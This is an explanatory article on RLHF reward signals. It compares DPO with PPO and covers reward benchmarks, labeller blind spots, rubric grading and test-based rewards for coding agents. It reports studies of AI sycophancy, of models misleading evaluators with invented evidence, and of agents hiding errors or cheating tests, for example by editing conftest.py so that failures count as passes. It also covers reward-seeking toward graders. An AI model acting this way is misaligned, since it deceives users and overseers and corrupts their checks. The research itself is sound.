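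GPT-4 was a new kind of simulated judge. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the wording of its prompt could change whether it favored DPO or PPO. When asked only which summary was better, it preferred DPO's to PPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results.

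### DPO and PPO on broader tasks

DPO's simplicity is still an advantage, but its lead over PPO has not held up. Xu, Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on dialogue and programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

The difference was much larger on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten that passed the public tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the model it started from. The DPO model solved none and wrote many meaningless code snippets. A version of DPO that trained in rounds on the model's own programs solved 3.2%.

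PPO could train on the true reward in both the film-review test and CodeContests, yet DPO did better on the film reviews and much worse on CodeContests. One likely reason is that language models easily write positive reviews, so a fixed set of pairs already contains good examples of nearly everything the model needs to learn. Correct programs are much rarer, and one wrong character can make a program fail. PPO trains the policy on whether its own new programs pass, which can correct the mistakes it tends to make.

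PPO's results also depended heavily on its settings. With small batches and none of the adjustments that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO lowered a model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised the success rate to 44.4%. A study that runs PPO with poor settings could easily make DPO look like the better method.

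In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more broadly, training a 13-billion-parameter model with each on five sets of preference data and testing it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A researcher who compared the algorithms only on Reddit summaries would have learned little about the effect of the data.

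### Testing the reward model alone

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers want to know beforehand whether a reward model is good enough. RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers, which takes much less compute. Ivison and colleagues checked whether its scores predicted how useful a reward model would be. They built four reward models from two sizes of language model and two sets of training data, UltraFeedback and a mixture of several datasets, and used each for best-of-$n$ and for PPO.

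| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-n | Average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy. The four policies differ by only 1.2 points, so their order may be partly chance. But a difference of nearly 19 points on RewardBench did not produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

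Benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ results more reliably than reinforcement learning results. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that scored higher on its test gave larger best-of-$n$ gains in mathematics and programming. This makes sense because best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that the benchmark may not contain.

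Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be a better guide. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which developers are less likely to have trained on. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best model in the published ranking averaged 84.1 but got only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

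One part of the test measures the gaps between scores. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences between the correct ones. If it scores "red" far above "green", a policy trained on it will learn to always say "red". A test that checks only which of two answers scores higher would not detect this problem.

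*RewardBench 2* scores correlated strongly with best-of-$n$ results and were helpful but less reliable for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues found that a policy could do much worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models, even when that reward model scored well. A benchmark gives each reward model one score, but its usefulness also depends on which policy trains on it. Developers can use the benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but they still have to train a policy and check its outputs.

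## What labellers reward and what they miss

A policy can get a high score for a bad output in two ways. The reward model may wrongly predict the labellers' choices and give a high score to something they would dislike, which is how heavily trained summaries got worse in 2020. Or the reward model may predict the labellers' choices correctly when the labellers are wrong. More labels reduce only the first error, because even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would reproduce the labellers' mistakes, and the policy would learn to exploit them.

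### A hand in front of an object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the robot and Atari work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its attempts from video, and it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The researchers added thick white lines to the video, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was simple because they could see what the video lacked. Measuring how often labellers agreed would not have revealed the problem, since they all saw the same misleading video.

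### Summaries that copied their source

The 2019 summarization models had a similar problem. After training on 60,000 labels, they copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they chose a copy of the source's first three sentences, which requires no training, over the models' summaries for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

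The models copied selectively. The Reddit model began its summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues could not attribute this to the reward model, because untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The authors themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the copying model, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For untuned GPT-2, 6 of each did. Another model learned from human-written summaries before it trained on the labels. It copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate, because it often swapped names or ran sentences together wrongly. Labellers still preferred the copying model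 to this one for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise information that wasn't in the text, but none about copying. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

This doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The second explanation is that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by mainly checking whether the words appeared in the source.

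Stiennon and colleagues later found a better justification for labellers' preference for copied sentences, at least for news. In 20 of a sample of 143 judgments, labellers had rated an article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from news sites, which editors often write for readers who have already seen the headline.

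The 2019 labellers' choices are harder to defend for Reddit posts. They preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's own summary 97% of the time, yet the 2020 team's labellers rated such copying poorly. The comparison isn't exact because the 2020 team used a filtered set of posts, but a reversal this large suggests that many of the earlier labellers were applying the wrong standard.

### What better labelling fixed

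The 2020 team trained its labellers closely and gave them a list of six qualities to look for, roughly in order of importance. Capturing the essence of the post came first, and being concise came fifth.

Copying largely stopped being a problem. By one measure, 46% of the adjacent word pairs in the larger feedback-trained model's summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation. For the smaller model, feedback raised the overlap slightly, from 49% to 53%.

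Length still affected labellers' choices, even though the human-written summaries were all between 24 and 48 tokens long. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted those choices from which models had written the summaries and how much longer one summary was than the other. When they set the difference in length to zero, the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart shrank by about a third.

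It is hard to say how much of that third was a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and the instructions put coverage above brevity. The reward model's contribution is easier to identify. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The labellers' taste for detail and the reward model's exaggeration of it therefore both favoured longer summaries.

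### Longer answers from assistants

An assistant's answers have no 48-token limit, so length can have a much larger effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. To separate better answers from longer ones, they grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

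| Data | Source of the labels | Average length before and after PPO | Share of the reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | People comparing answers | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange, technical questions | Users' upvotes | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% |
| RLCD, conversations | A language model prompted to write better and worse replies | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% |

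Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only how close an answer came to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, language-model judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on a real reward model. The results were equally close on the other two datasets. These judges may favour long answers, but picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave no improvement on WebGPT, so length alone can't explain the judges' preferences. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the model add description instead of repeating itself.

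The last column of the table shows that labellers were not the main cause of the preference for longer answers. WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The reward model was unsure about most of the training pairs, and where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. The policy trained on these scores learned mainly to write longer answers, although the labels only slightly favoured them.

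Balancing the training data by length worked well on Stack Exchange. The policy's answers became shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

### Agreeing with the user

Labellers who judged how happy sentences were had no stake in what the sentences said. But Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 chose between replies to their own messages, so a reply that agreed with them had an advantage. Agreeing with a user who is wrong is an example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways.

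Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more positively on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged in this way.

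To see whether people's choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used a logistic regression on the results to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features but, like every other feature, it changed the chance of an answer being preferred by no more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

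A further test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception and kept the one a reward model rated most persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

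The crowdworkers in this test did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from ignorance rather than a wish to be agreed with. Recruiting more people like them would not have helped much with the hardest cases.

Training on such judgments had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced two of the three forms measured. Human preferences seem to be one of several causes of sycophancy, and a reward that strongly discouraged it would have removed more of it.

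In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families to narrow down when sycophancy appears. The versions ranged from basic text training through imitation and preference training to release. Models with only basic training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with later training sometimes did. If the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as doubtful ones. This doesn't prove that labellers' choices are the cause, because the later training also includes imitation of example answers. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which fits earlier reports of sycophancy in models never trained on preferences.

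It is also hard to decide which answers count as sycophantic. A model that reconsiders when challenged may be servile or sensible. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways without testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This criticism applies more to a change of tone than to a false statement about rice.

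### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed the problem in a product that 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

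The reward based on users' thumbs up and down was only one of several changes in the update. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs up can record that a user enjoyed being encouraged, but not that they later regretted the decision the encouragement led to.

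The checks before release had the same weakness. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments trained it, because good results may show only that the model has learned to satisfy them. For the same reason, asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to find out whether it had learned to please them too much. OpenAI's explanation of the update is an early assessment without a published ablation, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem.

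### Evaluators who became worse at judging

Anyone who looks for flattery can see it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, which the researchers did not use in the training reward.

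For the questions about passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot comparisons and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code, so they based the reward on how people check code. Their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other. Gaps in what the tests check matter even more when agents train on automatic tests.

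After PPO training of 7-billion-parameter models, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had written each output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. Their approval rose in every case, while the models' accuracy hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs approved before and after |
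|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. A method that examines a model's internal activity had detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance here.

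The time limits make these results look worse than they might be in practice. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, and reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about fifteen. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. But people who label an assistant's answers for pay are often in a hurry too. Slower labelling also didn't prevent the problem, since the task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit. That reward model probably made mistakes of its own, but whatever their source, its mistakes also fooled new human readers, so training exploited a weakness that people and the reward model shared.

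Labellers had little room for error when judging whether a sentence was happy, because they could read all 24 tokens in seconds and a sentence is happy if it seems so to careful readers. Programs are harder to judge because one that seems correct may still be wrong.

### When labellers see only part of what happened

With more time, Wen's evaluators could have read the whole passage, but people who judge an agent may not have access to everything that matters. For example, a ChatGPT user who rates an answer drawn from a web search doesn't see the pages the model read.

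Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically, starting from an agent that installs software. The agent can send error messages to a place where the computer discards them, so a failed installation may leave the same clean log as a successful one. Suppose that a working installation is worth 4 points and a failed one −2, and that a labeller who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. The labeller then values a clean log at

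$$0.9\times 4+0.1\times(-2)=3.4.$$

| What happened | What the labeller sees | True worth | Labeller's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Clean log | 4 | 3.4 |
| Installation fails, agent shows the error | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| Installation fails, agent hides the error | Clean log | −2 | 3.4 |

If half of all installations fail, the labeller's average estimate is 0.7 for an honest agent and 3.4 for an agent that hides its errors, but the true average is 1 for both. Training on the labeller's comparisons therefore teaches the agent to hide errors without making it any better at installing. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the labeller's estimates more precisely.

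A more suspicious labeller doesn't solve the problem. If a clean log suggests only a 50% chance of success, its estimated worth falls to 1, which is still better than the −2 for a known failure. Suspicion also lowers the score of honest successes, so an agent could gain by printing a long log that proves the installation worked. If reading that log takes 1 point off the result's value to the user, a proven success is worth 3 instead of 4, but the labeller's estimate rises from 1 to 3.

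Lang and colleagues call the hidden error *deceptive inflation*, because it makes the agent's work look better than it is. They call the long log *overjustification*, because the agent gives up some true reward to make a good impression. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, a policy that is best by the labeller's estimates but not truly best must show at least one of these behaviours. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model, which are better conditions than RLHF has in practice.

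If developers knew exactly what labellers believe when they see a clean log, they could sometimes work out the true rewards from the labellers' choices. In other cases, several different rewards would explain the same choices, however many labels the developers collected. Developers rarely know labellers' beliefs that well, and a real log may run to thousands of lines. The 2017 researchers could draw white lines on the picture because they knew it lacked depth, whereas someone reviewing an agent's log may not know that anything is missing.

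### Helping people judge

The researchers who chose these early tasks expected human judgment to become the limiting factor. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people quickly and accurately judge work that is hard to evaluate. Ziegler and colleagues hoped to make debate possible. They pointed to a 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and others in which debating models improved question answering by quoting from a source text, though those models learned to convince other models, not people.

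The early researchers built the part of the plan that worked with labellers' unaided judgment, and companies put that part into products before the rest was ready. It would therefore be unfair to say the researchers mistook labellers' approval for quality.

In 2022 William Saunders and others at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and labellers who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Critiques suit summaries because a labeller can check the original text when a critique points to an invented detail. A labeller should also be able to check a critique of a program if it includes an input that makes the program fail.

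A critique is less useful when the labeller can't check it. On the hardest misconceptions, a persuasive critic could mislead a crowdworker as easily as a persuasive answer could, particularly if the critic also learned from people's approval. A critic that reads only the agent's log can't recover an error message the agent discarded, so it would have to inspect the computer to find the failed installation.

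## Where the reward comes from when agents use tools

Even a labeller with full access to an agent's computer would need time to inspect it. In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, so 5,000 comparisons took about five hours. If comparing two runs of a software agent takes half an hour, 5,000 comparisons take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues used to estimate their labelling costs, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $18,000 instead of about $36. The real cost would be higher because programmers who can judge a repair to a large program earn far more than the minimum wage.

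The 2017 team kept costs down by showing people short clips. A second and a half of video shows whether a robot is moving forward, but a short extract from a tool-using agent's run reveals much less. People can tell very little from ten steps of reading files, because the reading was useful only if the agent later changed the right thing.

The labeller may also not see all of an agent's work, because much of it ends up outside the text, in files, databases and sent emails. Some results appear late. For example, a bug fix may work at first but cause a failure months later, when somebody changes another part of the program.

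Developers have therefore looked for rewards that don't require a person to read every run. The main ones come from automatic checks of the outcome, models that grade the work against a rubric, and models that compare whole runs.

### Testing the result

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for software agents. Each task consists of a program with a fault, a description of the fault, and tests that a correct repair should pass. The agent searches the files, edits them and runs commands, taking up to 40 steps in the paper's training runs. It earns a reward of 1 if the final version passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The agent attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts.

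Rewarding an agent for passing tests removes most of the work of judging, since a computer can run the tests on every attempt. It also reduces the problem of hidden steps. An agent can hide an error message from someone who reads its log, but a test that starts the installed program will still fail if the installation failed. After 400 training steps with test results as the only reward, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 32.1% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects.

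The main weakness is that a group in which every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, provides no information. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ attempts have the same outcome is

$$p^K+(1-p)^K.$$

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups. Runs averaged about 19 minutes in Wu and colleagues' evaluation, so each all-fail group wastes about two and a half hours of agent time. The hardest tasks waste the most time, and they are also where the agent has the most to learn.

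Ties were common in the 2017 Atari experiments too, because the program that stood in for a labeller recorded two clips as equal when no points were scored in either, which happened often. Christiano and colleagues found these labels useful as long as there weren't too many, because the reward model could learn that the two clips were worth the same. When an agent is trained on test results, there is no reward model to learn from a tie.

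A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how the agent worked. A run that finds the faulty line but makes a small mistake in the repair gets the same 0 as a run that never opens the right file. Likewise, a careful change gets the same reward as a brittle one that happens to pass the tests.

### Rubrics graded by a model

No program can test whether advice to a patient is good. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that a common workaround for tasks without an automatic check is still a reward model trained on preferences. They object that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features, such as length and formatting. They propose instead writing a rubric for each prompt and having a language model grade answers against it.

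"Rubrics as Rewards" built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. For each prompt, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the criteria. The grades were the reward for training the Qwen model with GRPO.

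The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An outcome check is a rubric with one criterion that a program can verify.

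Fixed weights can give the same score to answers of different quality. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, so that the weights add up to 2.9, and the essential point is to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves this out but meets the other three criteria scores $1.9/2.9$, or 0.66. An answer that says to call an ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two criteria, gets the same score.

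In the second method, which worked best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues gave up this scale in 2019, but here one fixed model gives every mark, so the standard can't drift as it did when people adjusted to the policy's improving output.

In another experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and evaluated them on 1,000 others. HealthBench tests medical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

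| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a judge with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Marks from a judge with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Marks from a judge with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Marks from a judge with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

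Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the unguided score. Giving it a rubric added 8.1 points if the rubric was written without a reference answer and 12 if it was based on one. The human expertise in the reference answer therefore still helped, but people could supply it once per prompt, before training began, instead of judging the policy's outputs.

The rubrics had to be specific to each prompt. The policy did worse when the researchers used one generic list for every prompt, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. The same kind of list had worked for Reddit summaries, where good summaries of different posts have much the same qualities, but an assistant's prompts vary too much for one list to suit them all.

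Training with rubrics gave HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on scores a judge gave without a rubric. This probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini graded the policies both in training and in the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also do well on the test. Stronger evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where the relative gain was up to 7%.

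Rubrics can also supplement outcome checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining outcome checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. Other work in the survey uses rubrics to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which would earn full reward under an outcome check.

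How well a rubric works for grading agents is limited by how much the judge can see of what happened. A criterion such as "the agent tested its repair" is easy to grade from a record of the agent's commands. But to grade "the repair does not break anything else", the judge would have to know the program well or run more tests. A rubric written in advance may also leave out a harmful action that nobody expected the agent to take.

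### Comparing whole runs

Wu and colleagues used comparisons to recover information from groups in which every run has the same test result. Their method, published in October 2026, contains a small version of the procedure from 2017:

1. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and the tests divide them into passes and failures.
2. The model that made the attempts now acts as the judge. It compares pairs of attempts that had the same test result.
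3. For each pair, the judge names the better attempt and calls its preference slight, clear or strong. These count as weights of 1, 2 and 3.
4. A program fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt, so that the scores explain the judge's choices as well as possible.
5. The program turns the scores into a small bonus or deduction and adds it to the reward from the tests.

The judge sees the agent's commands, shortened versions of their results, and a correct repair that the agent never saw. The researchers removed the agent's written reasoning so that the judge would assess what the agent did rather than how confident it sounded. For failed attempts, the judge considers whether the agent searched the right part of the program, gathered useful evidence, and failed in a way it could have recovered from.

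In the main experiments, the researchers used the judge only on failed runs. A failed run earned between −0.15 and 0.15 and a successful one earned 1, so the judge could never rank a failure above a success.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With comparisons | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
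| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but appear in every row. To check whether they came simply from varying the rewards within tied groups, the researchers also tried random bonuses of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter model then scored 30.9% after 270 steps, about the same as with tests only, so the judge's choices evidently contained useful information.

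It is less clear what the agents learned from them. The share of runs in which the agent opened a relevant file before its first edit rose only from 73.3% to 74.8%, and the rate of testing after an edit rose from 30.1% to 31.1%. Comparing successful runs helped less than comparing failures. It raised the average from 31.0% to 32.0% but slightly lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries.

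The limit on the bonus may also restrict the judge's influence less than it seems to. For example, four attempts might all fail and get bonuses of 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15 from the judge. If training compares each reward with the average of the others, the best attempt has an advantage of 0.2, while the only success in another group of four would have an advantage of 1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes these figures to 1.4 and 1.7. The judge's opinion then affects the policy almost as strongly in a group where every attempt failed as a test result would.

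This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017, but without training a reward model. The earlier work on robots and summaries needed a neural network to score outputs nobody had compared. Here, each score applies to only one run and is discarded after the update. Each of the eight runs appears in five of the 20 comparisons, which is enough to rank them roughly without a network.

The comparison thus remained useful even without the human labeller and the reward model. It now has a smaller role, because tests decide whether the agent succeeded. This hybrid needs both tests and a known correct repair for every training task, so it can't be used for work that nobody has done yet or knows how to check.

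### Cheating the tests

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests, or the program that runs them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing programs that recognise the test cases and return the expected answers, training models on their test data, and playing down problems in their work.

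In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Monte MacDiarmid and others trained models in exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat in this way also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used competition programming problems and left three ways to cheat. One used a file called conftest.py, which a common testing program reads before it runs the tests. This file can make failures count as passes.

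In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, still learned to cheat at most strengths of the KL penalty. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had earlier trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did.

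The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst model trained on the invented documents misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across the tests, mostly because it was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of the cases that tested for this. A version of the same model trained without opportunities to cheat also became somewhat worse, so cheating can't explain all of the misbehaviour. In some models, reading the invented documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. These experiments confirm that agents readily learn to cheat on tests, but don't establish how often this changes their behaviour elsewhere.

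The KL penalty didn't prevent the cheating and may have made it harder to notice. With a coefficient of 0.02, one model more often attempted the problem honestly in its reasoning and then cheated without mentioning it.

### Siding with the grader

A model can cheat only if the tests have a fault, but it may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task properly.

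Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

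A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Besides promises, the researchers tested coding style, which has no moral content. They used documents to teach the models that graders and users prefer different styles, such as one kind of loop over another, and measured which style the models used in 14 coding tests. On average, versions from later in training used the grader's preferred style more often. When the documents instead described a disagreement between two parties who didn't grade the model, the balance between the two parties' preferred styles changed little during training. This makes it unlikely that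 the shift toward the grader occurred simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

The models sometimes wrote down their reasons. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model gave an even number. These written reasons are an unreliable measure because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Some models recognised the experiment as a test and chose the user's preference because they thought graders would reward that.

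The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatic checks, and did not find the effect. This could be because Olmo is less capable or was trained differently, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

### Why more varied training may not help

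The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is more varied training. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing policy that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been on the right. Moving the coin makes that habit fail. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will earn high rewards in every environment, so more varied training does not discourage reward-seeking.

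Training in more varied environments might even strengthen reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which a policy can earn reward either by learning the skills for each environment or by reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that. Skills learned in one environment may not help much in another, but reasoning about the grader helps wherever there is one, so each added environment reinforces it. In the simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at first.

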